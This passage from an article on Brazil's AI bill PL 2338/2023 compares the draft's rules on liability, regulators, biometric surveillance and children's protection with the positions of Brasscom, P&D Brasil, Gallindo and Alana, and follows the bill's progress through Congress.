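| State that AI is software | Defines AI as a "computer system" |
| Define AI by its techniques | Names machine learning and methods based on logic or knowledge, but also describes what AI does |
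| Rely on existing regulators | Keeps their role, under a central authority chosen by the government |
| Regulate after the fact where possible | Requires suppliers to assess the risk of every system before release |
| Base liability on fault | Makes liability strict for high-risk systems and presumes fault for the rest |
| Encourage codes of conduct | Lets companies and associations write them, and counts voluntary adoption as a sign of good faith |
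| Limit use by the state | Bans abusive social scoring by public bodies and restricts biometric surveillance |

The draft most closely matches Gallindo's views in its rules on surveillance. It would allow police to use continuous biometric identification in public places only with a judge's authorisation, in connection with an individual criminal case. Gallindo had described a similar position as his own opinion, but the draft also requires a separate federal law and limits the purposes, for example to finding missing people or pursuing crimes with a maximum sentence above two years. The similarity does not show that he persuaded the commission, since the European proposal contained similar restrictions and Senado Federal attributes the caution to warnings in many of the contributions it received.

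The arrangement for regulators is closer to P&D Brasil's request than to Brasscom's. The central authority would issue rules, impose penalties and maintain a permanent forum with the sector regulators. The forum is for public bodies, so it would not include the companies and civil society representatives that Gallindo had wanted on his council.

Brasscom's greatest loss was on liability. The draft classes AI as high-risk when companies use it for purposes such as selecting job applicants, assessing credit or supporting medical diagnosis. Suppliers of these ordinary commercial products could be liable without having done anything wrong. Even for lower-risk systems, the company would always have to disprove fault, whereas Gallindo would have let the judge decide whether it had to.

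Alana got some of what it asked for. The draft bans systems that exploit people's age to induce harmful behaviour, and requires systems aimed at children to be understandable to them. It does not treat every violation of children's rights as an unacceptable risk.

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies took up the bill in 2025, but it is unclear whether the Chamber had voted on it by December 2026.
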